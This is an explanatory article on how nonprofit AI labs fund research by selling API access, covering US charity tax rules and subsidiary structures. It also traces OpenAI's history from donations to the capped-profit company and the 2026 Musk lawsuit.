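# Nonprofit AI labs that sell API access: funding research without guaranteed investor returns

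## What a nonprofit lab can sell and what it can offer investors

A nonprofit AI lab researches and builds artificial intelligence but has no owners who may take its profits. It can charge for its work and end the year with money left over, but it has to spend that money on its mission. In the United States, such a lab is usually a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) grants this status on application. The charity pays no income tax on its grants or on most of what it earns in pursuit of its mission, and donors can deduct their gifts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started this way in 2015.

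A lab has to spend a great deal on advanced AI before it has anything to sell. Training a model means running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and the lab pays for the chips whether or not the model turns out well. Many training runs are experiments that never become a product, and the people who can design them earn very high salaries. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites the stock-market filing of Anthropic, a leading lab that makes the Claude models. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion, so it spent about $34.5 billion, or nearly $4 billion a month. Part of that went on serving customers, and a nonprofit with narrower aims could spend far less.

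Labs usually sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text over the internet to a model on the provider's computers and get a reply. The provider bills per million tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one, and typically charges more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Many providers use tiered access, with free or cheap use for some customers, such as academics, and full prices or higher limits for others. Serving requests takes chips and electricity, so if a lab charges $5 per million tokens and spends $3 on serving them, only the $2 margin can pay for research. The lab must also train a model before it can sell any tokens, so somebody else has to fund that first model.

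### What a funder can get back

A nonprofit is defined by the non-distribution constraint, which bars it from paying its surplus to founders, staff, donors or investors. The main federal regulation on charities, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), denies tax exemption to any organisation whose net earnings go even partly to private shareholders or individuals. It also requires that when a charity dissolves, its remaining assets go to an exempt purpose or to a government, never to members or shareholders. The rule on dissolution matters more to start-up investors than the ban on dividends, because they mostly expect to make their money when the company is sold or goes public.

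A nonprofit can still borrow, because interest at a market rate is an expense, like rent, that it owes whether or not it makes a profit. Reasonable salaries are also an expense, but the lab cannot give its researchers shares, which technology start-ups often use to compete for staff. Very high salaries now cost it extra. An excise tax on pay above $1 million used to cover only a tax-exempt organisation's five best-paid employees. Both chambers of Congress voted to remove the five-employee limit in the tax act of July 2025, according to the *Federal Tax Legislation Tracker* (2026) from Independent Sector, an association of American nonprofits.

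So a funder can stand in one of three positions, and arguments about nonprofit labs often blur them.

| Form of funding | What the funder can demand | If the lab fails | If the lab earns a fortune | Can a nonprofit offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan at fixed interest | Repayment plus interest, on set dates | Whatever creditors can recover | Repayment plus interest, no more | Yes |
| Shares | A part of any profit the company pays out | Usually nothing | A part of the fortune | No |
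| Gift | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

Only the loan carries a guaranteed return, and that guarantee is a legal promise that a bankrupt borrower cannot keep. A share is a claim on any profits the issuer makes, but there may be none.

Investors stay away from nonprofits because a nonprofit cannot issue them a claim on its profits, not because it cannot guarantee a return. Venture investors, who buy shares in young companies, never have a guarantee, and they expect to lose money on many of their purchases. OpenAI's capped-profit company, which it set up in 2019 to take outside money, gave investors a claim on profits but is an extreme case of offering no guarantee. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes the company's warnings that investors might see no return at all and would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".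 Chan Loui, writing separately, cites an estimate that the structure still brought in more than $20 billion.

A loan is a poor substitute for shares when a lab is likely to fail. Suppose a new lab has a one-in-ten chance of earning enough to repay its debts, and its lenders otherwise get nothing. To break even on average, a lender needs ten dollars back for every dollar lent, which is 900% interest. If the chance of repayment is *p*, the interest rate must be at least 1/*p* − 1, ignoring inflation and the time until repayment. At *p* = 0.9 that is about 11%, which a business might well pay. A shareholder facing one-in-ten odds needs no fixed rate, because the shares may be worth thirty times their price if the lab succeeds. Debt suits a lab that already has steady sales. A lab with nothing to sell yet needs gifts or shareholders, but the law bars a nonprofit from having shareholders. A loan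 whose payments rise with the lab's profits might not avoid this restriction, because it resembles a share.

Nonprofits can still run large businesses. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, points to hospitals and universities, where nonprofits often outcompete companies, and to Civica, a nonprofit maker of generic drugs. It also cites Henry Hansmann's theory that buyers who cannot easily judge what they are getting may trust a seller with no shareholders to enrich. An AI lab's customers might reason likewise, since they can hardly check how a model was trained or what happens to their data. This trust helps a lab sell access to its models, but the lab still needs other money to build the first one.

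### When a charity owes tax on its sales

Under the IRS's *Definition of unrelated trade or business*, a charity owes tax on sales income if the sales are a trade or business, are carried on regularly, and are not substantially related to its exempt purpose. Selling API access all year clearly meets the first two conditions, so whether a nonprofit lab owes tax depends on the third. To count as substantially related, the sales must "contribute importantly" to the lab's mission in some way other than funding it.

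A lab has a fair argument that its API income should be untaxed if its mission includes getting AI into people's hands. Aprill and her co-authors note that OpenAI's founding certificate listed the "distribution" of AI technology among its purposes. Selling API access arguably carries out that kind of mission, much as performing for audiences trains students at a performing-arts school. The regulation gives the school's ticket sales as an example of untaxed income.

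If a charity runs an activity on a larger scale than its mission reasonably needs, the income from the excess is taxable. A charity may also owe tax if it processes the products of its research further before selling them. The IRS gives the example of a scientific organisation that keeps an experimental dairy herd. The organisation can sell the milk and cream untaxed because they are still in the state in which the research produced them. If it turns them into ice cream, it owes tax on the income from those sales, unless making ice cream itself advances the science.

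Under Treasury rules, a nonprofit that keeps a dairy herd for research can treat milk sales as related to its exempt purpose, but generally not sales of ice cream made from that milk. The Treasury wrote these rules decades before anyone sold access to a hosted model, and a careful lawyer could argue that API access resembles either product. A trained model is the direct product of research, so selling a copy of its parameters looks like selling milk. Hosting the model around the clock, with billing, customer support and promises about reliability, looks more like a further business, as making ice cream is. But most users cannot run a large model themselves, so hosting may be the least a lab can do to pass its work on. A polished app for office workers would be harder to defend than plain API access for programmers.

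In another of the examples, a museum has a theatre for educational films and opens it in the evenings as an ordinary cinema. The cinema income is taxable even though the museum needs the theatre for its mission. By the same reasoning, a lab that bought chips for research and used them at night to serve paying companies could not treat the income as related to its mission just because the research needs the chips. Tiered prices do not solve this. Free or cheap access for academics is the easiest tier to connect with a scientific mission, but it earns little or nothing. Full-price access for companies would have to fund the research, and it is the tier most likely to count as unrelated.

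A lab that pays tax on unrelated sales would still keep most of the profit. The rate is 21%, the same as for companies (KPMG, 2025), and it applies to income after deductible costs. A lab with $50 million of unrelated API sales and $30 million of deductible costs would owe $4.2 million on the remaining $20 million and keep $15.8 million for research. A nonprofit could also license its model to an independent company for a royalty, and it would generally owe no tax on the royalty if it did none of the selling.

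### The exclusion for research income

Congress excluded some research income from the tax on unrelated business income. A 1954 IRS ruling sets out the statutory wording, which covers research for government bodies, research by colleges, universities and hospitals, and research by organisations that exist primarily to do fundamental research whose results are "freely available to the general public". The National Law Review's *Proposed Tax Legislation* explains that an organisation of this last kind currently owes no tax on income from any of its research, including work for a paying client. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to narrow the exclusion to research that is itself publicly available. The Senate removed that change, according to Independent Sector, so the broader exclusion still applies.

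Income from selling model access probably does not qualify. The exclusion covers income from research *performed for* somebody, whereas an API customer buys the use of a finished model. Baylor University's (2022) guidance on the tax adds that, under the regulations, activities that ordinarily accompany commercial or industrial operations do not count as research. Running a metered online service sounds very much like one of those activities. A contract to study a model's failures or develop a new training method for a company is much more likely to qualify.

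The condition about free availability also conflicts with selling API access. A lab could meet it by letting anyone download its model's weights (the trained parameters), but any cloud company could then host the same model and undercut the lab's price. If the lab keeps the weights private to protect its margin, it may no longer count as an organisation whose results are freely available, and could lose the exclusion on its research contracts as well.

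Secrecy for clients raises a related problem. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) concerns a scientific charity that does contract research for companies, which receive any patents. Under the ruling, the work is in the public interest if the charity publishes the results reasonably promptly, but an unrelated business if it agrees to keep them secret for the sponsor's business reasons. A lab that builds custom models for companies under confidentiality agreements would be close to the second case.

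### When sales endanger the exemption

Losing its tax exemption would be much worse for a lab than paying 21% tax on some of its income. Under the main regulation, a charity may run a business even as a substantial part of its activities, provided the business furthers its exempt purpose and the charity does not exist primarily to run an unrelated one. No fixed percentage applies, and the IRS weighs all the circumstances, including how large the business is relative to the charitable work. If the API advances the lab's mission, its income is untaxed and its size poses little risk to the exemption. If it does not, the lab owes tax on that income, and the exemption becomes harder to defend as the API business grows.

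Courts have taken exemptions away on this ground. In *American Institute for Economic Research v. United States* (1962), the U.S. Court of Claims ruled against a nonprofit that did economic research and published the results, because the judges considered its sale of two publications "a pure business activity carried on for gain". The Supreme Court had already held in 1945, in a case about the Better Business Bureau of Washington, that a single substantial non-exempt purpose disqualifies an organization from exemption, however many exempt purposes it also has.

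A nonprofit that gives its software away can still be refused tax exemption. GiftLaw's *Tax-Exempt Status Denied for Software Organization* (2026) reprints a letter in which the IRS refused exemption to a group that wrote free, open-source tools for mobile apps. Anyone could use the software for any purpose, and the IRS treated that as a substantial non-exempt purpose. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Denies Open-Source Software Company’s Tax-Exempt Request* (2025) reports a similar refusal the year before. An earlier refusal went to the Yorba Foundation, which wrote desktop software for Linux and had waited nearly five years for an answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the IRS had fundamentally misunderstood open source. These decisions give a lab that releases open weights to anyone some reason to worry, though perhaps not much. Such letters bind only the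 applicant, and in the 2026 letter the IRS tested the group's work against the definitions of "charitable" and "educational". An AI lab would more naturally apply as a scientific organisation, and for that the regulation covers both applied and basic research if it serves the public.

However, a scientific organisation cannot keep more than an insubstantial part of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research unless it makes them available to the public without discrimination. It is unclear whether paid API access at posted prices would satisfy this requirement for a model with secret weights. The regulation does allow an exclusive licence to one company when that is the only practicable way to bring the invention to the public.

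### Taxable subsidiaries, public benefit corporations and program-related investments

Lawyers therefore tend to advise a nonprofit with a serious commercial product to put it in a taxable subsidiary, a separate company that the nonprofit owns or controls. The law firm Partridge Snow & Hahn's *Key Considerations for Creating a For-Profit Subsidiary of a Public Charity* describes this as a growing trend among charities. The main advantages are that a large business threatens the parent's exemption much less when it is in a separate company, and that the company can issue shares. The subsidiary does not save tax, since it pays the same 21%.

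If a subsidiary that the lab owns outright earns the same $20 million of taxable API profit, it has $15.8 million left after tax. It can pay that to the lab as a dividend, on which the lab generally owes no further tax. If outside investors own 40% of the shares, a full payout gives the lab $9.5 million and the investors $6.3 million. The investors receive their share in return for the capital they put in before there were any sales. Unlike with dividends, a nonprofit usually owes tax on royalties if it owns more than half of the company that licenses its model.

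Aprill and colleagues explain that a subsidiary taxed as a corporation blocks unrelated income from reaching its nonprofit parent. A partnership doesn't block that income, and the parent has to show that the joint activity serves its charitable purpose. In an IRS ruling they discuss, a university and a video-training firm each owned half of a venture for training teachers. The university had sole control over the curriculum and the instructors, and it kept its tax exemption.

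Investors who fund a subsidiary also put pressure on it. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2025) criticises American law as misdirected because it strictly limits the businesses that private foundations may control, yet lets other nonprofits control companies with few safeguards against outside investors. A lab funded by a single donor may count as a private foundation, which would make it harder for the lab to own a sales subsidiary.

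The subsidiary can be an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Delaware introduced the form in 2013 (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*), and Anthropic is one of the AI companies that chose it. A public benefit corporation is not a charity, so it pays tax and may distribute profits without limit. Its public purpose is also easier to neglect. Chan Loui notes that a typical Delaware public benefit corporation answers only to its own board on whether it serves that purpose. A charity needs a court's approval to change its purpose, with the state attorney general taking part.

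A foundation can offer softer terms through a program-related investment, which is a loan or share purchase made mainly for a charitable purpose. The IRS requires that earning income not be a significant purpose of the investment, and asks whether investors who care only about profit would probably accept the same terms. If they would, the investment is harder to justify, though the foundation may keep a large profit if it is incidental. The Council on Foundations' *Examples of Permissible and Impermissible Program-Related Investments* includes a below-market loan to a small business in a run-down urban area that ordinary lenders would not finance on terms it could afford. A foundation could lend to a nonprofit lab in the same way, or buy shares in its subsidiary. Ropes & Gray's *New Regulations Expand Opportunities for Program Related Investments* (2016) reports that the Treasury's examples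 apply equally to benefit corporations. A foundation can meet the IRS test most easily when commercial investors have turned the lab down. If venture funds are competing to buy the shares, a foundation that pays the same price will struggle to show that profit is not a significant purpose.

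## OpenAI from 2015 to 2018: frontier research paid for by donations

For its first three years, OpenAI tried to fund leading AI research with donations alone. It launched in December 2015 with Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, as co-chairs. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It also told the IRS that it had no plans to help develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

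Musk doubted the structure before the launch, emailing Altman in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better. OpenAI (2024) published that email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, one of several collections of old messages it released while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose what to include, so the collections probably favour its side.

### How much of the $1 billion arrived

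OpenAI announced at its launch that its backers had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The backers included Musk, Altman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that would sound "hopeless", so he suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover any shortfall, as OpenAI (2024) recounts in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*.

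OpenAI received less than a seventh of the $1 billion. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) puts its cash donations at $137 million. Other totals are as low as $130 million, mainly because they stop at different years. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show total contributions of $96.9 million by the end of 2018, $130.5 million by the end of 2019, $133.2 million by 2020 and $138.2 million by 2023. The returns also count some non-cash gifts, which in 2018 included $5 million of listed shares and $600,000 of intellectual property, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. Subtracting the intellectual property from the 2023 total gives $137.6 million, which is close to OpenAI's own figure, though OpenAI does not explain how it calculated that.

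From 2015 to 2018, OpenAI relied on donations, which totaled $96.9 million. It received another $33.6 million in 2019, the year it set up its capped-profit company.

Musk gave about $38 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he confirmed that figure, "in strict monetary terms", when he testified in April 2026, although he had written on X in 2023 that he had donated $100 million. The $38 million is about 28% of $137 million, which fits OpenAI's statements that he gave less than $45 million and less than a third of the cash.

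Musk's share was much larger at the start. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complained that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. The tax returns make this believable because OpenAI had recorded $47 million by the end of that year, and 70% of that is $33 million. In testimony quoted in *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*, Musk said he had been giving $5 million a quarter and paying $3 million a year in rent for OpenAI's main office. So when he stopped the quarterly gifts in 2017, OpenAI lost most of its income. Hoffman then covered salaries and running costs.

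OpenAI says it also received cloud credits and discounts worth at least $50 million each from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, and $1.8 million from Amazon. These seem to be in addition to the donations, since the non-cash gifts itemised in the 2018 return do not include them. Their face value totals more than $100 million, but a discount is worth its face value only if the lab would otherwise have paid full price.

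Some donors wanted influence in return for their gifts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, noted that its grant gave it no equity in OpenAI. It made the grant chiefly for the chance to play a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, joined OpenAI's board.

### Where the money went

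OpenAI spent about $91 million over the three years. The figures in the table come from its tax returns, as reproduced by ProPublica and Civic Intelligence.

| Year | Donations recorded | Total spending | Pay and benefits | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $7.1 million (63%) | $2.3 million (21%) |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $15.8 million (55%) | At most $12.9 million (45%) |
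| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $15.4 million (30%) | $30.6 million (59%) |

The 2017 figure for computing is an upper limit because it covers everything except pay.

OpenAI's cloud computing bill rose thirteenfold in two years. Spending on pay fell slightly in 2018, even though OpenAI reported 113 employees that year, up from 52 in 2016, partly because it had paid heavily for a few star hires at the start. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, received $1.9 million in 2016 and $175,000 in 2018. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI, which had no shares to offer, was losing people almost entirely over pay.

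OpenAI ended 2018 with $18.9 million in cash, enough for less than five months at that year's rate of spending. Yet Altman told Musk in December that it should have enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. He must have been counting on money or computing credits that OpenAI had not yet received. In 2019 its work moved into the capped-profit company, and the nonprofit's spending fell to $3.3 million, as Fortune (2026) reports.

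### How the estimate reached $10 billion

The founders initially believed that ideas mattered more than computing power. In February 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive computer clusters were well worth having but played "a less important role". By June 2017, he held nearly the opposite view.

Sutskever explained that a lab with more computers used to be able to run more experiments at once, but could not run one big experiment any faster. At that time a university lab could keep up with Google, because the extra small experiments were not worth much. Then several groups worked out how to run a single experiment on hundreds of chips, so it could be a hundred times bigger than one machine could handle and take about as long. Sutskever now attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and he estimated that the smallest cluster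 a lab needed to be competitive had grown 10 to 100 times.

OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. Each experiment on a simplified one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger.

In July 2017 he estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 of the graphics chips that labs use for training, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. After that, he thought hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, but that OpenAI could ultimately build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with less than $10 billion of it. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable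 work.

The $10 billion figure was originally an upper limit on total hardware spending. In his most hopeful forecast, Sutskever expected AGI in six to eight years, so spending would average at most $1.3–1.7 billion a year. He also expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. By November 2017 the founders were telling Musk they would eventually have to raise $10 billion, and OpenAI says it still used that estimate in 2019.

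*OpenAI and Elon Musk* describes the founders as realising in 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". Exponential growth might have raised their needs that high eventually, but they needed much less at the time. In his notes from November 2017, Brockman gave $150 million as an upper bound for 2018 and added that, for now, more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster".

The estimate turned out to be far too low for a lab that wants to stay at the frontier. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $10 billion in less than three months.

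### The alternatives to a donation-funded lab

In July 2017 Brockman suggested to Musk that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become an AI research and hardware company in 2018, and later turn into a government project, with two question marks in place of a date. Over the next seven months the founders considered at least six ideas for OpenAI's future.

They came closest to agreeing on a for-profit company with Musk in charge. In August OpenAI's program beat one of the world's best Dota players in a one-on-one match, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step. In September he had a public benefit corporation registered as Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. He wanted to be its chief executive, own a majority of the shares and appoint four directors, with one seat each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk told the jury in 2026 that he expected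 his majority to shrink quickly as other investors joined. Sutskever and Brockman feared that he would end up with absolute control over AGI, and on September 20 they wrote to tell him so. Musk called off the talks that afternoon. He replied that he would not fund OpenAI again until they had firmly committed to stay, since otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup".

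He then offered to support the nonprofit on conditions, which Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, passed on in October. He wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever to stay for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. They never accepted. They doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough money and worried that Musk could start a competitor anyway.

Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI says the merger would have given it a budget of $1 billion right away, and more each year. But its staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Sutskever had already objected in September that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. Brockman wrote in November that they would have preferred a benefit corporation, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

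The founders also considered joining with Cerebras, a start-up that designs AI chips. Sutskever thought that exclusive access to its hardware would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. By September he expected any purchase to go through Tesla, but the talks with Musk collapsed and no purchase followed.

One unusual proposal was for a for-profit subsidiary to raise the whole $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed to it in mid-January 2018 and said it solved the long-term funding problem. Two weeks later he rejected it, predicting "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved. By then the founders no longer liked the idea either.

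In the November notes, Brockman ranked a benefit corporation with a suitable control structure first among the remaining options, a nonprofit with plenty of funding second, and quitting to do something of their own third. Musk left the board in February 2018. Altman testified, according to The Mendocino Voice, that the remaining directors approved a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors. OpenAI announced it in 2019 as the capped-profit company, a structure close to Brockman's first choice.

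### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use them for the charitable purpose he intended, and that Altman and Brockman broke the trust and enriched themselves by building a for-profit business. He asked for up to $134 billion, payable to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove both men and undo the restructuring, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The trial lasted three weeks in April and May 2026 in Oakland, California.

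On May 18 the nine jurors found, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The time limit for the trust claim was three years. OpenAI argued that this period had begun long before, since Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, by his account, the cap on profits ended. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had twice declined to decide the question before the trial because it depended on disputed facts (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but she accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft for aiding the breach. She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been "prepared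 to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The jury therefore never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI broke it, though both sides had argued the point at length. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that no document or testimony showed any restriction on Musk's gifts or any promise to remain a nonprofit. After the verdict, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it was "not a technical decision". Molo correctly noted that the court had made no finding on the trust, and said he would appeal. Donors to other nonprofit labs still do not know whether they could object if a lab later built a company on a gift they made without written conditions.

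### Could donations have been enough?

OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that a for-profit company was the only viable way to keep pace with rivals such as Google DeepMind, according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*. The jury did not have to consider whether that was true, but the emails and tax returns partly support it.

OpenAI briefly tried to raise more in donations. Late in 2017 the founders decided to fundraise as a nonprofit "for a time to see what was achievable". They aimed for $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million, as The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) reports from Altman's testimony. According to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, $20 million of the 2018 total came from a pledge that a donor had made in 2017, so new gifts that year came to about $30 million.

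OpenAI made only a limited effort to raise donations. It reported no fundraising expenses in 2018 and used no professional fundraisers. Its largest donor had just stopped giving, and the two founders who did much of the asking would have preferred a company to a nonprofit. Musk thought the task was hopeless. He told Brockman that he had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who had not even stopped by the office, and that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion. In January 2018, Brockman reported that the people they had approached had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments.

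The shortfall also had a lot to do with Elon Musk's promise to donate. If the backers had paid the full $1 billion, it would have covered more than six years at Brockman's upper bound of $150 million a year. Altman testified that Musk had "not come through on his promises", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk explained that he had lost confidence in the team. Either way, the episode is better evidence of the danger of relying on a single donor than of how much donors as a whole would have given.

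There is little sign that OpenAI looked for government money. Apart from Brockman's undated "government project", the published emails discuss advising government rather than getting funds from it. OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 and 2018 list every contribution under a heading that excludes government grants, so it received none in those years. In 2018, a grant of billions was unlikely for a laboratory of about a hundred people, but a smaller grant or time on public supercomputers might have been possible.

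OpenAI more or less ran a smaller research programme in 2018. It spent about a third of Brockman's upper bound, and that year it trained a robot hand to handle objects with new dexterity and a Dota team that beat very strong human players. But it would not accept a smaller programme permanently. Sutskever's 2017 memo made having "the best AI results each year" a condition of being in the business of building safe AGI, and a lab with that aim has to spend about as much as its richest competitor.

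OpenAI's argument is strong for that aim, and some of the best evidence comes from Musk. In December 2018, he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change, and wrote that "even raising several hundred million won't be enough". OpenAI would have had to raise donations at perhaps 20 or 30 times the 2018 rate every year. A lab content to study safety, or to build good models a few years behind the leaders, could have operated on much less money. Donors also have far more money to give to AI now than in 2018.

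Musk and his lawyers did not really dispute that OpenAI needed capital. Musk, who runs a for-profit AI company himself, testified that he had nothing against such companies. He objected to people starting a charity, with the donations and moral standing that brings, and then turning it into a business, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The need for outside investment explains why OpenAI had to sell investors claims on its profits, but it doesn't by itself determine how large the founders' share should have been or how much control the charity had to give up.

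## OpenAI from 2019 to 2026: capped returns, a paid API and the end of the cap

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019, about a year after Musk left the board. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. OpenAI LP could sell investors a claim on its profits and give its staff something like start-up shares. In exchange, everyone with a stake accepted a cap on their returns, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The caps lasted until October 2025.

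### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions while limited partners contribute money or work and take a share of the profits. The nonprofit owned the general partner, a small company called OpenAI GP LLC, and investors and employees became limited partners. The nonprofit's board could therefore run the business without owning most of it. Aprill and colleagues infer from the nonprofit's tax filings that its share was 50% or less.

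Microsoft held its stake in a subsidiary that the partnership mostly owned and the general partner also managed. The subsidiary had chosen to pay tax as a corporation, so its sales did not count as the charity's unrelated business income.

OpenAI also wrote rules to protect the mission from the people who stood to profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including every decision about payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result.

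The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could get at most $1 billion back. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the extra $500 million would go to the nonprofit. If OpenAI never made a profit, the investor would lose the $10 million and have no claim against anyone.

OpenAI expected later caps to be lower, and it negotiated them with each investor. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects public statements, quotes Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". The post suggests calling OpenAI a company that tends to negotiate profit caps rather than a capped-profit company. Microsoft's terms fit Altman's remark. Its documents from early 2023, which came out at the Musk trial, show a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times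 its money.

### Who got paid first

The trial also covered the order of payment. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about it as an expert witness for Musk (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

Under the 2023 terms, each holder had a "target redemption amount", the most it could receive. OpenAI would first pay the holders up to their targets, which totaled $275 billion. Anything left would go to the nonprofit.

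The nonprofit had its own target of $6.08 billion, in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. The target was 100 times the value of its contribution, so the nonprofit seems to have been treated as another first-round investor in this first stage. Its target was about 2% of the total, while Microsoft's was about a third. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really fifteen times as important as the nonprofit's.

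Within the first stage, some holders may have been paid before others. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts the earliest investors and employees first. In its account, Microsoft then takes most of the profits until it recovers its $13 billion, and continues to share in them until it reaches its own cap. Sacra sells research on private companies and does not work from the contracts, so its order is less certain than the two stages Schizer described.

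The targets also grew. Microsoft's $92 billion target was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it in full. Four such rises would bring it to about $191 billion before inflation. OpenAI could reinvest all of its income and pay investors nothing for years, but from 2025 each year of waiting raised the amount it had to pay them before the nonprofit received any of the remainder.

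### What OpenAI promised its investors

OpenAI promised its investors no payments. Its paperwork began with a large purple box warning that the partnership might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so. The operating agreement for Microsoft's level of the structure advises viewing an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and adds that it may be hard to know what role money will play once AGI exists. Aprill and colleagues point out that the agreement's warning about the high risk of loss is conventional. It is much rarer for a company to tell investors that it need not try to make a profit.

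Employees signed similar terms. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) covers a group company that seems to have held employees' stakes, and it opens with nearly the same warning. In other ways the stakes worked much like start-up shares. Unless the company agreed otherwise, a quarter vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three. Employees who left and did not sign a release of legal claims within 60 days lost their whole stake, including the vested part.

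These stakes gave OpenAI a way to address the problem Brockman had described to Musk in 2018, that it was losing people over pay. They also gave employees a financial interest in the company's value, which later affected the nonprofit's control.

### Who invested anyway

The first investors included Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures. OpenAI says that round raised more than $100 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion later in 2019. Together, the two sums were about eight times the total cash donations the nonprofit received over its whole history.

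Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that he learned of the capped-profit structure at a dinner and found it "surprising and interesting", according to the technology news site GeekWire. He had never seen one before. In June 2019, he and the finance chief, Amy Hood, asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Scott warned in their memo that Google had used its own AI training infrastructure to pull ahead.

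Microsoft invested again in 2021 and made its largest commitment in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT launched. Mathews and Kahn reported in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (2023) that it planned to invest up to $10 billion. With its earlier investments, this brought its total to about $13 billion, but it had no seat on OpenAI's board. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Fortune (2023) that it was unusual for people supplying so much capital to have no say in how a company used it.

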